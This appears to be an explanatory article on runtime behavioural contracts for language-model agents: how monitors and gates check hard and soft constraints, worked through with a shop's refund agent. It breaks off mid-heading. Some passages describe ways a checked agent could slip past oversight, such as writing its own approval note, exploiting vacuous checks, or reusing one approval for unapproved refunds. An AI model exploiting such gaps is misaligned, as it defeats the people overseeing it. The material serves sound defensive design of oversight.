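# Runtime behavioural contracts for AI agents: hard constraints, soft constraints and recovery windows

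## What a behavioural contract for an AI agent is

A runtime behavioural contract is a machine-checked list of conditions that an AI agent has to meet while it works, together with the response to each violation. The agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up orders, moving money or editing files. An ordinary program outside the model checks each condition against what the agent has done or is about to do. Some conditions are hard constraints, and a single violation of one breaches the contract. Others are soft constraints, which the agent may violate temporarily if it complies again within a set number of steps, called the recovery window. Most of these ideas are decades old and come from software engineering and real-time computing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combined them into the form that later authors compare their own designs with.

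### A refund, step by step

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a text containing its instructions and the session history so far, and it produces either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, then the model runs again, until the task ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that the model's reasoning has external effects only through tool calls.

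Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for customer service, and the shop's rule is that any refund above €100 needs a supervisor's approval first. A session might go like this:

| Step | Action of the agent | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | A customer has reported that a €240 coffee machine arrived broken |
| 1 | Looks up the order | The order is on file: €240, delivered six days ago |
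| 2 | Calls the payment system for a refund of €240 | The payment system confirms that the money has left |
| 3 | Writes the customer a reply with two jokes about bad coffee | The customer has the reply |

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's run. Bhardwaj writes it as (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where states s and actions a alternate; a step is one action plus the state that follows. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's actions as positions in the trace and record each tool result with the call that produced it.

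Step 2 broke the shop's rule because no supervisor had approved the refund earlier in the session, even though it went to the right customer for the right amount. A checker that looks at each call in isolation can detect that €240 is more than €100, but not whether a supervisor agreed. Xiao and colleagues use a similar refund policy as an example because the verdict depends on both the current call and the actions before it.

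### Instructing, logging and enforcing

The shop may well have told the agent "do not refund more than €100 without approval". Such instructions usually go in the system prompt, the standing text at the top of everything the model reads, and a capable model will follow them most of the time.

The shop could also run a monitor, a program outside the model that evaluates the contract as the agent works. If the monitor only reads the trace, it detects the breach at step 2 and logs it. A manager finds the entry the next morning, after the customer has received the €240.

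To prevent the breach, the shop has to put the monitor between the agent and the payment system, so that the refund call takes effect only if it passes the check. A monitor in this position, called a gate, blocks the call and returns a refusal to the agent as the result of step 2. The agent can then ask a supervisor. Monitoring researchers had terms for this difference long before language-model agents. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, call a monitor's reaction passive when it leaves the running program alone, or nearly so, and active when it changes what the program does.

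Papers about agents often use the word "enforcement" for both, so it helps to check which one an author has built. Bhardwaj puts "runtime enforcement" in the title, but much of that enforcement is logging by the distinction above. When an agent violates a soft constraint, the framework's monitor, AgentAssert, only sends a notification by default, and the deploying company must write its own handler for anything more. In the trial on live models, hard violations were logged with no attempt at recovery.

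An instruction in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will comply, because the prompt is only part of the text from which the model computes its next output. The instruction makes the forbidden call less likely, but the model can still make it, and no downstream component encodes the rule. Bhardwaj says that prompts have no formal semantics, verifiable guarantees or enforcement mechanism. The customer's message and tool results also enter the same text and may contain their own instructions. For this reason, Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, treats retrieved content and tool responses as untrusted input and asks that access checks hold even when the model obeys a command hidden in them. Good behaviour in conversation is also weak evidence of good behaviour in actions. Bhardwaj cites experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira in which safety training that worked on text did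 not carry over to tool calls.

Song adds a more mundane problem and considers it the larger one. Most changes in an agent's behaviour come from outside the team that owns it, such as when a provider retires a model version or a policy office revises a rule. If only the prompt states what the agent should do, the team has nothing separate to test the changed agent against. The team then patches the prompt, but a patch for one case often breaks another because every part of a long prompt can influence every other part. This is a reason to write the contract down even if nobody builds a gate.

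### Design by Contract

The word "contract" comes from a method for writing ordinary software. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) illustrates the method with a courier in Paris. The client must provide a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and the courier owes the client nothing if the package is too heavy.

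In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine and the supplier is the routine. A precondition states what must be true when the call begins (the package is light enough), and a postcondition states what the routine guarantees when it ends (the package has arrived). Meyer's example from real code is a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree. Its precondition is that the child exists, and its postcondition is that the node is now the child's parent and the node's count of children has gone up by one. An invariant applies to a whole class of objects. It must be true once an object exists and again after every routine that outside code can call on it, but it may be false while a routine is running.

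Meyer treats every violation as evidence of a bug, in the caller if the precondition failed and in the routine if the postcondition failed. Checking these conditions at runtime is therefore mainly a debugging aid, and programmers can switch it off when they compile. Meyer also argues that a condition should be in either the precondition or the body of the routine, "but never in both", because redundant tests add complexity, which leads to errors.

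Much of this stops working when the supplier is a language model. Design by Contract assumes that the same input gives the same output, so a fault can be fixed permanently once it is found. A model may comply with a rule ninety-nine times and break it on the hundredth, given the same input. Song notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the monitor has to stay on after release and violations have to be handled while the agent runs. The ban on double checking no longer applies either. The rule is in the model's prompt, and a separate program checks it again because the model can't be relied on to follow it.

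Song keeps the three old terms but changes their meanings. Preconditions cover the evidence the agent must have and the requester's authority. Postconditions describe a class of acceptable outcomes, because no single string is correct, and these may include declining to answer or passing the case to a human. Invariants are prohibitions that something outside the model enforces. Xiao and colleagues keep more of Meyer's division of blame. Their contracts separate assumptions about the environment (the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisation data) from guarantees by the agent (refunds stay within the authorised limit), so a wrong refund caused by bad data does not count against the agent.

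### Checking one run

Runtime verification, the research field concerned with testing a program's behaviour as it runs, grew out of a workshop first held in 2001. Ahrendt and colleagues contrast it with model checking, which considers every possible execution of a system and can establish that none of them breaks a rule. The number of states to examine soon becomes unmanageable, so in practice model checking covers parts of a system or simplified models of it. Runtime verification examines a single execution, either under way or recorded, and gives precise answers about that execution only.

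Contracts for agents almost have to be checked at run time, because there are too many possible executions to verify in advance. For the shop's agent, these include every message a customer might write and every reply the model might give. Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, intercepts unsafe actions with a program derived from a formal model of the environment, but Bhardwaj points out that nobody can write such a model for open-ended conversation. With runtime checking, a thousand sessions without a violation do not prove anything about the next one. A gate can still stop a forbidden call in that next session if the contract's author thought of the condition and the monitor can evaluate it.

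### Hard and soft

In the refund session, step 3 may also have broken a rule, if the shop wants its agent to sound professional. The agent can write a better message at the next step and little harm remains, whereas a refund already paid is hard to get back. Bhardwaj separates soft constraints from hard ones on this basis. The examples of hard constraints are a ban on revealing personal data, spending limits and prohibited tools. The soft ones include professional tone and warnings about response time or the token budget (the amount of text the model may process). The distinction matters in practice because a model that produces text by sampling will occasionally break a rule, and if every lapse counted as a breach, almost every long session would fail.

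Engineers of real-time systems, where a correct result that arrives late can be a failure, have similarly distinguished hard deadlines from soft ones for decades. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, give the example of a car with computer-controlled brakes. The deadline is hard because the command must reach the brake within a fixed delay after the driver presses the pedal, or there may be an accident. A video player that shows 40 frames a second has 25 milliseconds to decode each one. This deadline is soft because a missed frame causes some blocky patches, and frequent misses make the film unpleasant to watch.

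In real-time control, the line between hard and soft constraints is less sharp than the names suggest. When a control program misses a deadline, the machine may reuse the previous command, and it often keeps working adequately. Problems arise when misses are too frequent or too many occur in a row. Weakly-hard constraints, a category between hard and soft, therefore limit the pattern of misses. *SAW* (2020), a paper on a tool for analysing such systems, uses a common form of the constraint, a pair (m, K), which means that at most m of any K consecutive runs of a task may miss their deadlines.

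A recovery window is similar to an (m, K) limit, but it caps how long the agent may take to return to compliance rather than how often failures occur. Bhardwaj claims to be the first to make a bounded recovery period a formal parameter in the definition of contract satisfaction. That may be true for contracts, but the broader idea of tolerating failures within a strict bound is clearly older.

The analogy with real-time deadlines fails for hard constraints. Lipari and Palopoli explain that engineers establish hard deadlines before deployment, by calculating from each task's worst-case running time that the schedule will always fit. Nobody has a comparable worst case for a language model, so "hard" describes how seriously the author of an agent's constraint takes a violation. Whether a violation can occur depends on whether a gate blocks it. Even when designers have done the calculation, Lipari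 and Palopoli advise them to make sure the software stays in a consistent state after a missed deadline, in case the calculation left something out.

### The proposals so far

Contracts for language models began with single calls. In 2025 Leoveanu-Condrei proposed a layer that attached preconditions and postconditions to each model call, which Bhardwaj names as the closest predecessor. Meanwhile, other groups were writing rules for whole agents. AgentSpec pairs triggering events with conditions and enforcement actions. Agent-C checks the order of actions while the model is still generating them, for instance that an agent logs in before opening records. In early 2026 Ye and Tan used the name "Agent Contracts" for a different kind of rule, which limits how much time, money and text an agent may use.

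Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) followed on 25 February 2026. It is meant to specify an agent's behaviour over a whole session and to limit its drift, the gradual movement away from what the contract describes. Bhardwaj supplies AgentAssert and the contract language ContractSpec, as well as a set of theorems and a trial on seven models. The author was then a senior manager at Accenture. A title-page footnote reads "Patent pending" and makes the release of the software and test suite subject to intellectual-property clearance.

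Later in the year, Bhardwaj returned to the narrower question of who decides that a piece of work is finished. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) write in *Bounded Loops* that in the most widely used agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent declares it finished in its own output. They want this decided by a gate that the agent cannot write to. They also tested their own gates and found 47 that passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. All 47 were in code that had passed review and shipped.

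ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, also dates from 2026 and came after ABC, which they discuss as related work. It aims to use one contract both to stop forbidden tool calls during a session and to score recorded sessions afterwards, without using a language model for the checks. Xiao and Liu list an affiliation with the company Sponsio Labs, and Xiao and Nuzzo are at the University of California, Berkeley.

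Agentic Behavior Engineering is also from 2026, and Song names ABC as the closest prior work. Song aims to give companies a working method that covers who writes the contract, how a team tests each release against it and how to handle failures in production. The paper separates the roles of model and software as a gate requires: "The model proposes actions; the external control environment authorizes and executes them." Song signs as an independent researcher and adapted parts of the text from a guide written with colleagues in Microsoft's Azure Architecture Center. The paper contains no controlled experiment on a language model, and Song calls Bhardwaj's results stronger evidence than anything in it.

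The literature on these designs is young and fairly small. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents, and included 38. They judged runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce rules, but with guarantees that so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

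## Writing a contract and judging whether its conditions hold

### The parts of an ABC contract

Before a program can check a policy such as "be careful with refunds", somebody has to turn it into conditions that come out true or false. Bhardwaj sorts these conditions into a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions. The monitor tests them once, on the state before the agent's first action, so they suit facts like "the customer has signed in". A supervisor's approval can't be a precondition, because the agent only asks for it halfway through the session.

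I_hard and I_soft contain the invariants, which are conditions on the state that the monitor tests at every step. The state covers the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's working memory and whatever the monitor can observe of the outside world. G_hard and G_soft contain conditions on actions, such as spending limits and forbidden tools. Bhardwaj calls these governance constraints. "Governance" has a narrower meaning here than it usually does in "AI governance" and refers to rules that a program can test on an action as the agent runs.

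The recovery mapping, R, takes a violated soft constraint and the current state, and returns a list of corrective actions with a fixed maximum length. When R has no entry for a combination of constraint and state, the monitor emits a RecoveryFailed event and escalates to a human or to the program that coordinates the agents. Hard constraints have no entries in R.

The tuple has no counterpart to Meyer's postconditions, so it doesn't specify what the agent should have achieved by the end. An agent that politely refused every refund request could satisfy such a contract, unless whoever wrote the contract managed to express the goal as an invariant.

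The distinction between states and actions is also rather loose. Bhardwaj lists a ban on emitting personal data among the invariants and forbidden categories of output among the governance constraints, although sending a message is an action in both cases. Rules that depend on both the state and the action are harder to express. A governance constraint is defined on the action alone, so it can check whether a refund is above a limit but not whether a supervisor approved it earlier. The paper's formula for the compliance score contradicts this definition by letting every constraint use both the state and the action.

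### A contract for a refund agent

ContractSpec, ABC's contract language, expresses the tuple in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values. Each constraint has a check that usually compares one field with a value. AgentAssert's documentation lists 14 operators for these checks, including comparisons, set membership, text patterns and tests for whether a field exists. One of them, `expr`, accepts short expressions over several fields. Bhardwaj left out loops and function definitions so that nobody can insert executable code into a contract.

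The running example from here on is a shop somewhat stricter than the one that sold the coffee machine. It trades in dollars, wants a recorded approval before any refund, and lets its agent pay out at most $200 at a time. The layout follows Bhardwaj's published examples, with made-up rules and field names:

```yaml
contractspec: "0.1"
kind: agent
name: refund-agent

preconditions:
  - name: signed-in
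    check: {field: session.signed_in, equals: true}

governance:
  hard:
    - name: approval-before-refund
      check: {field: output.refund_without_approval, equals: false}
    - name: refund-limit
      check: {field: output.refund_amount, lte: 200}
    - name: no-card-number
      check: {field: output.card_number_found, equals: false}

invariants:
  soft:
    - name: tone
      check: {field: output.tone_score, gte: 0.7}
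      recovery: rewrite
    - name: cites-policy
      check: {field: output.policy_cited, equals: true}
      recovery: rewrite
    - name: length
      check: {field: output.word_count, lte: 120}
      recovery: rewrite
    - name: next-step
      check: {field: output.next_step_stated, equals: true}
      recovery: rewrite
    - name: language
      check: {field: output.customer_language, equals: true}
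      recovery: rewrite

recovery:
  strategies:
    - name: rewrite
      type: inject_correction
      actions: ["Rewrite the reply so that it meets the failed rule"]

satisfaction:
  p: 0.95
  delta: 0.2
  k: 2
```

The last block sets the tolerance (delta) to 0.2 and the recovery window (k) to 2. One of the five soft constraints may therefore fail at a step without starting the recovery window. If more fail, the agent has two steps to return to within the tolerance. The value p is the minimum probability with which the contract should hold over a session. The refund contract follows Bhardwaj's paper, which defines k as a number of steps. The AgentAssert documentation instead describes k as the maximum number of violations before an alert, and its sample contract also gives one constraint a separate `recovery_window`.

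The approval rule looks simple because the contract only compares the field `refund_without_approval` with "false". The difficult part is in the code that connects the agent to the monitor, which has to detect that the agent is asking for a refund, search the session for an approval, and fill in the field. The rule is about the order of these events, but a manager who reads the contract will not find that order there. The same code also has to set `refund_amount` to zero in any step without a refund, or the contract will have no value to compare.

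### Two other ways to write it

Xiao and colleagues put the order of events into the rule itself. Their contracts use linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, in a version for traces that end. The shop's three hard constraints would look like this:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| No refund before approval | (¬Call(refund) U OutHas(request_approval, "approved")) ∨ G ¬Call(refund) |
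| At most $200 | G (Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 200) |
| No card number in a message | G ¬Said(card-number pattern) |

G means "at every step", U means "until", and ¬, ∨ and → mean "not", "or" and "if … then". The approval rule requires the agent to make no refund call until the approval tool has returned "approved", or to make none all session. Without the part after "or", a session in which nobody wanted a refund would wrongly count as a violation, because "until" requires the approval to come eventually.

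Call, OutHas, Num and Said belong to a fixed vocabulary of about 20 tests. Others count how often the agent has called a tool, measure the length of a reply, or check whether the caller holds a permission. Each test examines either the agent (its calls and their arguments) or its environment (tool results, user input, permissions), and an assumption may use only tests of the environment. At any moment a contract has one of three values. It is FAIL if the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, IDLE if the assumption has failed beyond repair and the agent therefore need not meet the guarantee, and ACTIVE otherwise. A call for a $240 refund makes the limit FAIL at once. A rule that a confirmation must follow each refund stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is outstanding, and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without one.

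Some rules can't be expressed in the fixed vocabulary. Of the shop's five soft constraints, ContrAgent could test the length of a reply and, with a text pattern, whether it contains a policy number. It has no test for tone, and Xiao and colleagues leave harms in free-form text to a separate check.

A contract in Song's Agentic Behavior Engineering has five parts: the context and preconditions, the input that triggers the work, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and an "operating envelope" of limits on time, text, tool calls and cost. The acceptable outcomes serve as the postconditions that Bhardwaj's tuple lacks. For the shop, they might be paying a refund, declining it and citing the policy, or handing the case to a supervisor.

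Song's contract states its rules in ordinary language, so no program can run it directly. Each rule has a permanent identifier, such as R03, that the tests, gateway settings and logs refer to. The shop could rename its refund tool without changing the contract, but it would have to edit the ContrAgent formulas above. The drawback is that somebody has to take the extra step of translating R03 into whatever blocks the call, and then keep the two consistent.

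Song is also the most careful of the three about missing information. Each piece of required evidence must carry a status: resolved, empty match (the search worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. If any required item is unresolved, for example because the approval service timed out, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. A true-or-false field like `refund_without_approval` can't record these statuses, so the programmer who fills it in decides, perhaps without noticing, what a time-out means.

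### Where the truth values come from

AgentAssert tests values that the developer supplies, and doesn't read the agent's messages itself to judge qualities such as politeness. In the quick-start example in AgentAssert's documentation, the developer passes the monitor a flat list of finished values at every turn, such as `pii_detected: False` and `brand_tone_score: 0.85`. The monitor then tests whether 0.85 is above the threshold. Something else must have produced that score, and ContractSpec doesn't specify what it should be or how good it has to be.

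Bhardwaj tested ABC's monitor on 200 synthetic scenarios, and it found every violation. Each scenario was a trace of five to eight steps with the field values already filled in, so the perfect score shows that the monitor compares values correctly. Bhardwaj says the score does not measure detection on live agents. The package documentation now reports 100% on 293 scenarios, which is unsurprising for code that compares given values with thresholds.

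For the refund contract, the values could come from these places:

| Constraint | Source of the value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before refund | Log of the approval tool | The log is unavailable, or the approval was for another order |
| Refund at most $200 | Amount in the tool call | Very little, if the currency is fixed |
| No card number | Text pattern for 13 to 19 digits | The agent spells the digits out, or splits them over two messages |
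| Tone at least 0.7 | Classifier or language-model judge | The score depends on the judge and its prompt |
| Policy cited | Text pattern for a policy number | The number is real but irrelevant to the case |
| At most 120 words | Word count | Practically nothing |
| Next step stated | Language-model judge | The judge accepts a vague promise |
| Customer's language | Language classifier | Very short replies |

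The exact tests are the most reliable because they check a tool's name, an argument or a counter, and always give the same answer for the same trace. But they depend on the surrounding software to report events accurately, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for their counters.

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories or give it a score. It returns a number, and someone has to choose a threshold for it. The 0.7 threshold in the refund contract comes from AgentAssert's sample contract. On another classifier's scale, the same threshold might accept rude replies or reject normal ones.

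A language-model judge is a second model that reads the reply and answers a question about it. It is the most flexible source and the hardest to define precisely. Bhardwaj's trial on live models used one. Song allows such judges only after calibration, and lets them return "Indeterminate" when they can't reach a conclusion. Song counts an Indeterminate verdict as a failure for rules about safety or abstention, but for rules about quality leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately. If the monitor accepted only true, false or a number, the judge would have to guess in these cases.

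### How errors add up over a session

Small error rates become a problem because the monitor makes so many judgements. Even in a modest case, with a 12-constraint contract and a six-turn session, it makes 12 × 6 = 72. The contracts that come with AgentAssert have between 11 and 16 constraints.

A usable error rate comes from a related task. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a language model compare access rules with the sentences they came from, and it wrongly flagged about one correct rule in 40, or 2.5%. Judging a customer-service reply is a different job and may well be harder. If each of the 72 judgements had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, then for a session in which the agent did nothing wrong:

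- the expected number of false alarms is 72 × 0.025 = 1.8
- the chance of no false alarm is 0.975⁷² ≈ 0.16

So about 84% of flawless sessions would contain at least one recorded violation. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

The calculation overstates false alarms for a contract with many exact tests. In the refund contract, perhaps three constraints (tone, next step and language) need a model to judge them. That makes 18 fallible judgements in six turns, and about 37% of flawless sessions would have at least one false alarm. The errors are also probably not independent. A judge that marks down short sentences will do so turn after turn, which leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions.

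The effect of a false alarm depends on the constraint. With a tolerance of 0.2, one false alarm among five soft constraints does no harm by itself, but any false alarm on a hard constraint is counted as a breach, or causes a false block if the monitor is a gate. This is a good reason to use exact tests for hard constraints wherever possible, and to distrust any count of violations per session reported without the judge's error rate.

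It is harder to notice when a check wrongly passes, because nothing happens. *Bounded Loops*, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes two ways a strict-looking check can let almost anything through. In the first, which they call vacuity, a check passes because its subject is missing. This was the fault in the 47 gates from their own code. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the same reference list that it used for validation, so it never examined a made-up case from a law reporter that was missing from the list. The shop would make the same mistake if its code for `policy_cited` tested only that every policy number in the reply exists, because a reply with no policy number would pass.

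The other defect is self-attestation, where the agent being checked supplies the value that the check reads. Suppose the code for `refund_without_approval` looks for the approval in notes that the agent keeps. The agent can then approve its own refund by writing "approval received". Requiring the note to exist doesn't help, because the agent has written one. The code has to read the approval from a system that the agent can't write to.

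Testing finds some of these defects, but a good result can mislead. After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran them on 209 pieces of work that they had deliberately broken, and the gates accepted none. However, they had already used that set of defects to make the repairs. When they froze the gates and broke the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3%.

### Translating a policy document

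Most companies already have their rules written down in handbooks and operating procedures. Translating them by hand into rules that software can enforce is slow, so several groups have had language models do it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level. An agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies for $0.028 each, compared with roughly $11 each at a US software engineer's rates. All of the rules compiled, and only two needed another attempt.

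A rule that compiles is well formed, but it may not mean what the policy meant. This gap has been the main finding of the literature for some years. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, and note in their abstract that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were correct.

The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of planning puzzles into a formal planning language. It introduced an algorithm that decides whether two formal versions describe the same puzzle. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a puzzle that had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. Gemma 2 27B, the best of the models trained specifically for the task, described the right puzzle 34.2% of the time.

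These numbers are weak evidence about refund policies in late 2026, because the puzzles involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and the models are more than two years old. Many errors also had a narrow cause. The models added object types that the given version of the language did not use, apparently because versions in their training data did. The gap between 96.1% and 24.8% is still relevant, since a syntax check would have missed nearly all of the mistakes.

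Newer results vary with the target language. The work closest to translating a company policy is by Habib and colleagues, who used a 27-billion-parameter model on a local server to translate 714 sentences from public requirements documents into access rules. They marked the translations themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one, and judged 95.7% faithful to the original sentence. To get this result, they had the model only fill in a fixed template (who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, under which condition) and used a conventional program to build the rule from it.

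Rules about order and time seem to be harder. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given no examples, was 69.4% accurate at translating text into a logic that also covers what groups of agents can bring about. Only 21.3% of the answers matched the reference exactly, so a language model did most of the scoring. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as the target formula gets larger and its time conditions more deeply nested. The length of the original text has a less consistent effect. The shop's approval rule is short and has little nesting, so it should be among the easier ones to translate.

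A common failure is a formula that has the right structure but uses the wrong names. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula in only 8.3% of cases, mainly because its names did not match the ones it had been given. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues have the language model first "lift" the sentence to a formula with placeholders, such as (¬a U b) ∨ G ¬a for "refund only after approval". A conventional program then replaces a and b with tests from the fixed vocabulary, which keeps out invented tests, although the formula can still be wrong. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) built a translator for robot commands that chooses only among permitted symbols and answers. They note that this guarantees valid syntax but not the intended meaning, and that the translator can't correctly translate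 a command whose formula lies outside its range.

For the remaining errors, Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to check. They inspected all the contracts in their experiments before use, and leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. Habib and colleagues tested an automated version of this check, in which a program writes each rule as an English sentence and a language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Together with a few simple tests, this flagged 10.5% of the sentences (about 75) for human review, and those contained 26 of the 31 errors. Structural tests alone found a much smaller share. When the group's earlier system inserted 120 errors into correct rules, for example by giving access to a patient's whole record instead of an identification number, its structural tests caught 11.

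The kinds of error matter as much as the number. In 18 of Habib and colleagues' 31 cases, a permission or duty in the text didn't become a rule, and in four more the rule lost its condition. A lost condition turns "may issue a refund after approval" into "may issue a refund". Conditions can also be lost after a perfect translation if the enforcement software can't express them. The software Habib and colleagues used couldn't, so a plain export would have granted 98 of 715 permissions more widely than the policy did. They recommend a stricter export that leaves those permissions out and has the application check them.

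Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the review as well. One language model reads the agent's prompt, tool descriptions and policy documents, and writes rules in Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services. A conventional program then checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the source text. If either check fails, the first model tries again. They tested this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Another team had already coded 23 of those rules by hand.

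In a replay of recorded sessions, the generated rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary sessions that had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to wider coverage, but overly strict rules would also produce them. The generated rules blocked 85 of the 86 sessions in which the agent tried to write to a record. The study didn't measure how many tasks the agent could still finish or how many of the rules were faithful to the policy, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

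### Rules that contradict each other

A company's policies come from several departments, and often nobody checks them against each other until a program has to follow them. If the shop's fraud team requires a call to a credit bureau in every session and its privacy team forbids any such call, no session can satisfy both rules, even though each could be satisfied alone.

Xiao and colleagues test for this before the agent runs. They join all assumptions and guarantees into one formula and check whether any trace could satisfy it. If none can, the software lists the smallest groups of rules that cannot all hold together, which here would be the two about the credit bureau. It then discards groups whose assumptions can never hold at the same time, since those rules never apply together. The check includes basic arithmetic, so it detects that "at most five calls" contradicts "more than seven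 calls".

This test can miss contradictions that depend on a trigger. Suppose the fraud team's rule is "after a refund request, call the credit bureau next". Any session without a refund request satisfies both departments' rules, so the large formula can be satisfied and the test finds no conflict. Yet every session with a refund request must break one of the rules. An author can catch this conflict by adding the trigger to the test, so that it checks for a satisfying trace that includes a refund request.

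Rules can also seem to contradict each other when their conditions are ignored. A program that ignores the time would treat "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes" as a conflict. Habib and colleagues therefore store the condition with each rule. They treat a permission and a ban on the same action as an error if the conditions are identical, and only issue a warning if they differ.

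Bhardwaj describes a structural check for contracts in ContractSpec, which covers, for example, the link between a constraint and its recovery strategy. A refund limit of $200 and a minimum refund of $250 would both be well formed, even though no refund could meet both. The soft constraints can also conflict in practice without contradicting each other logically. A reply that cites the policy, states the next step and stays polite may not fit into 120 words, and a rewrite that fixes one failure can cause another. Only a trial with real replies will show whether that happens.

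### Rules that nobody wrote

Even a contract with faithful rules, accurate tests and no contradictions covers only the behaviour its author thought of. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that this limits its own guarantees, because enforcement at run time can't recover the missing intent if the policy omits a required condition. It recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the text. This check catches requirements that were never turned into rules, but not requirements missing from the text.

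One experiment suggests that gaps in the rules can matter more than errors in the tests. Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts over 5,435 recorded sessions in which customer-service agents had acted unsafely, and the contracts detected 75.1% of them. When they replaced the most influential test with one that was always right, detection rose to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules. Most of their tests were exact checks on tool calls, so a contract that relied heavily on tone scores would probably produce more test errors.

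Some gaps are deliberate. For another benchmark, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that need facts from the company's database. Song tries to find accidental gaps by turning each rule into concrete situations, with a mandatory category for attacks, and reviewing them with the people responsible for the policy. This helps with rules that have an obvious opposite, but it still depends on someone thinking of the case.

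The refund contract has a gap of this kind. Suppose a supervisor approves a $60 refund for one order, and the agent then makes three $200 refunds to a different customer. An approval is on record before each refund, no refund is above $200, and no message contains a card number, so all three hard constraints hold at every step. To close the gap, the shop would have to tie each approval to one order and one amount, and count the refunds made under it.

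## Hard constraints: rules that allow no violation

If the shop's agent pays a refund without approval, nothing it does later can make that session compliant. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, whether or not it has anything to do with danger. "No reply over 120 words" is one too. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses a definition by Leslie Lamport. For every trace σ that violates the rule, there has to be a step i at which the matter is already settled:

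σ violates the rule ⟹ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i] followed by τ violates the rule

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the trace and τ is any continuation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a program that opens a forbidden file and cannot then "un-access" it. Similarly, even if a customer sends the $180 back, the trace still contains a refund that nobody had approved.

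"A confirmation must follow every refund" is a liveness property, meaning a rule the agent can always still satisfy, rather than a safety property. No finite part of the trace can show a violation, because the agent can still send the confirmation as long as the session continues. Bhardwaj classes all of ABC's hard constraints as safety properties.

### A rule as a small machine

To check "no refund before approval", a monitor doesn't have to reread the whole session at every step. It only has to keep track of which of three states the session is in. A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with a table of moves between them, and this one fits in a few lines:

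| Current state | Approval tool returns "approved" | Agent calls refund | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Approved | Breached | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached |

No move leads out of Breached, which is the safety property in table form. Here are two sessions about a $180 coffee grinder:

| Step | Session A | State | Session B | State |
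|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Waiting | Looks up the order | Waiting |
| 2 | Asks for approval and gets it | Approved | Refunds $180 | Breached |
| 3 | Refunds $180 | Approved | Asks for approval and gets it | Breached |
| 4 | Writes to the customer | Approved | Writes to the customer | Breached |

The sessions contain the same four actions, and only the order differs.

Software can produce such a table from a formula. ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, instead keeps the part of the formula that the session still has to satisfy and rewrites it after every event, so it never builds the whole table. In session A, the approval reduces the formula to "true". In session B, the refund reduces it to "false". The work per event doesn't grow with the length of the session. With a complicated formula, however, the monitor may report a violation late, because the formula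 can become impossible to satisfy before the rewriting reduces it to "false".

The table also shows that part of the gap in the refund contract exists because no refund moves the state out of Approved. If a refund moved the state back to Waiting, each approval would cover only one refund.

When ContrAgent works as a gate, it rejects the refund call in session B and removes it from the monitored trace, so the state stays at Waiting and the agent can still ask for approval.

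### What a monitor can enforce

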